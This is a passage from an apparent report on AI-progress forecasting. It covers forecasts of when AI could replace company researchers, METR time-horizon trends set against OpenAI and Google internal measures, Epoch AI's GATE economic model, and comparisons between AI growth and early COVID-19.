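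Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure. In these, the median date for AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the forecast later. Their simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They all now think this milestone will probably come in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Since these estimates rely heavily on METR's assessment and Anthropic's own figures, they could all be wrong for the same reason.

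The time-horizon trend is a partial check, and it doesn't show the doubled pace. On METR's original tasks, horizons had doubled about every 3.6 months (109 days) since 2024, the same rate that Kinniment and colleagues report for November 2026. If Anthropic's progress has sped up so much, one might expect horizons to double faster. But that trend covers public models from all companies on different tasks, and Anthropic's fastest gains may be in models it has not released.

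### Time horizons and real work

Many people read the time-horizon trend as a forecast of how much work AI will be able to do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, horizons derived from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, he calculates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's own figure was about 12 minutes.

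The gap is smaller at a lower success rate. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, so METR's estimate of 27 hours is roughly ten times as long. In real work, agents also fail many short tasks, so their success rate seems to fall slowly as tasks get longer. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary jobs, and that models score much lower when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

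Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This slower growth matters more than the size of the gap. If the ratio stayed constant, a given ability would arrive a fixed number of doublings late. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, or about a year at 3.6 months each. If the ratio keeps growing, so does the delay. His evidence covers only a few months and two companies, and he answers several objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead and that some of the tasks may be impossible. So far, METR's trend has a better record of forecasting METR's measurements than of forecasting useful work.

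### GATE and the economy

Epoch AI's GATE, released in March 2025, extends a model of AI progress to the whole economy. In the model, spending on chips and research increases effective computing power, which automates a growing share of work tasks. Automation raises output, and part of that output pays for more chips. Users can change the assumptions and see how investment, automation and economic growth respond.

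Forecasters can already check GATE's projections of investment and computing power, since companies report their spending each year. Economists can measure the share of tasks that AI has automated only roughly. GATE projects that growth will speed up later, so a few years of ordinary growth would not settle whether it will. Even the investment projections are hard to score, because GATE calculates how much investment would be best for society. If companies spend less, the model may be wrong about AI, or investors may be more cautious than the model's ideal planner. Like Imperial's projection of an epidemic without any response, GATE's output assumes conditions that may not hold.

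### Comparisons with early COVID-19

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, compared doubts about AI with the weeks before the pandemic, when many people dismissed a virus whose case numbers were doubling steadily. He argued that observers saw AI still making mistakes and concluded that it would never do important work. He extended METR's trend and predicted that models would work on their own for full eight-hour days by the middle of 2026. On METR's measure, the 50% horizon passed eight hours in February 2026, months ahead of his date. It is harder to judge whether models could work on their own for full days, because the measure describes the difficulty of tasks and allows the model to fail half the time.

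The entrepreneur Matt Shumer made the same comparison in a widely read essay in February 2026. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that METR's chart uses a 50% success threshold and covers mainly coding, so it offers little evidence about whether AI can be trusted with other jobs. The S-shaped fit that appeared the same month supported a different objection, that the curve would soon bend, but that prediction has held up poorly.

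Epidemiologists trusted the early growth in COVID-19 cases because they knew how the virus spread and that nearly everybody was still susceptible. METR's trend line had no such explanation in 2025. AI speeding up AI research could be one, but forecasters have no equivalent of the susceptible population from which to estimate how much room for growth remains.
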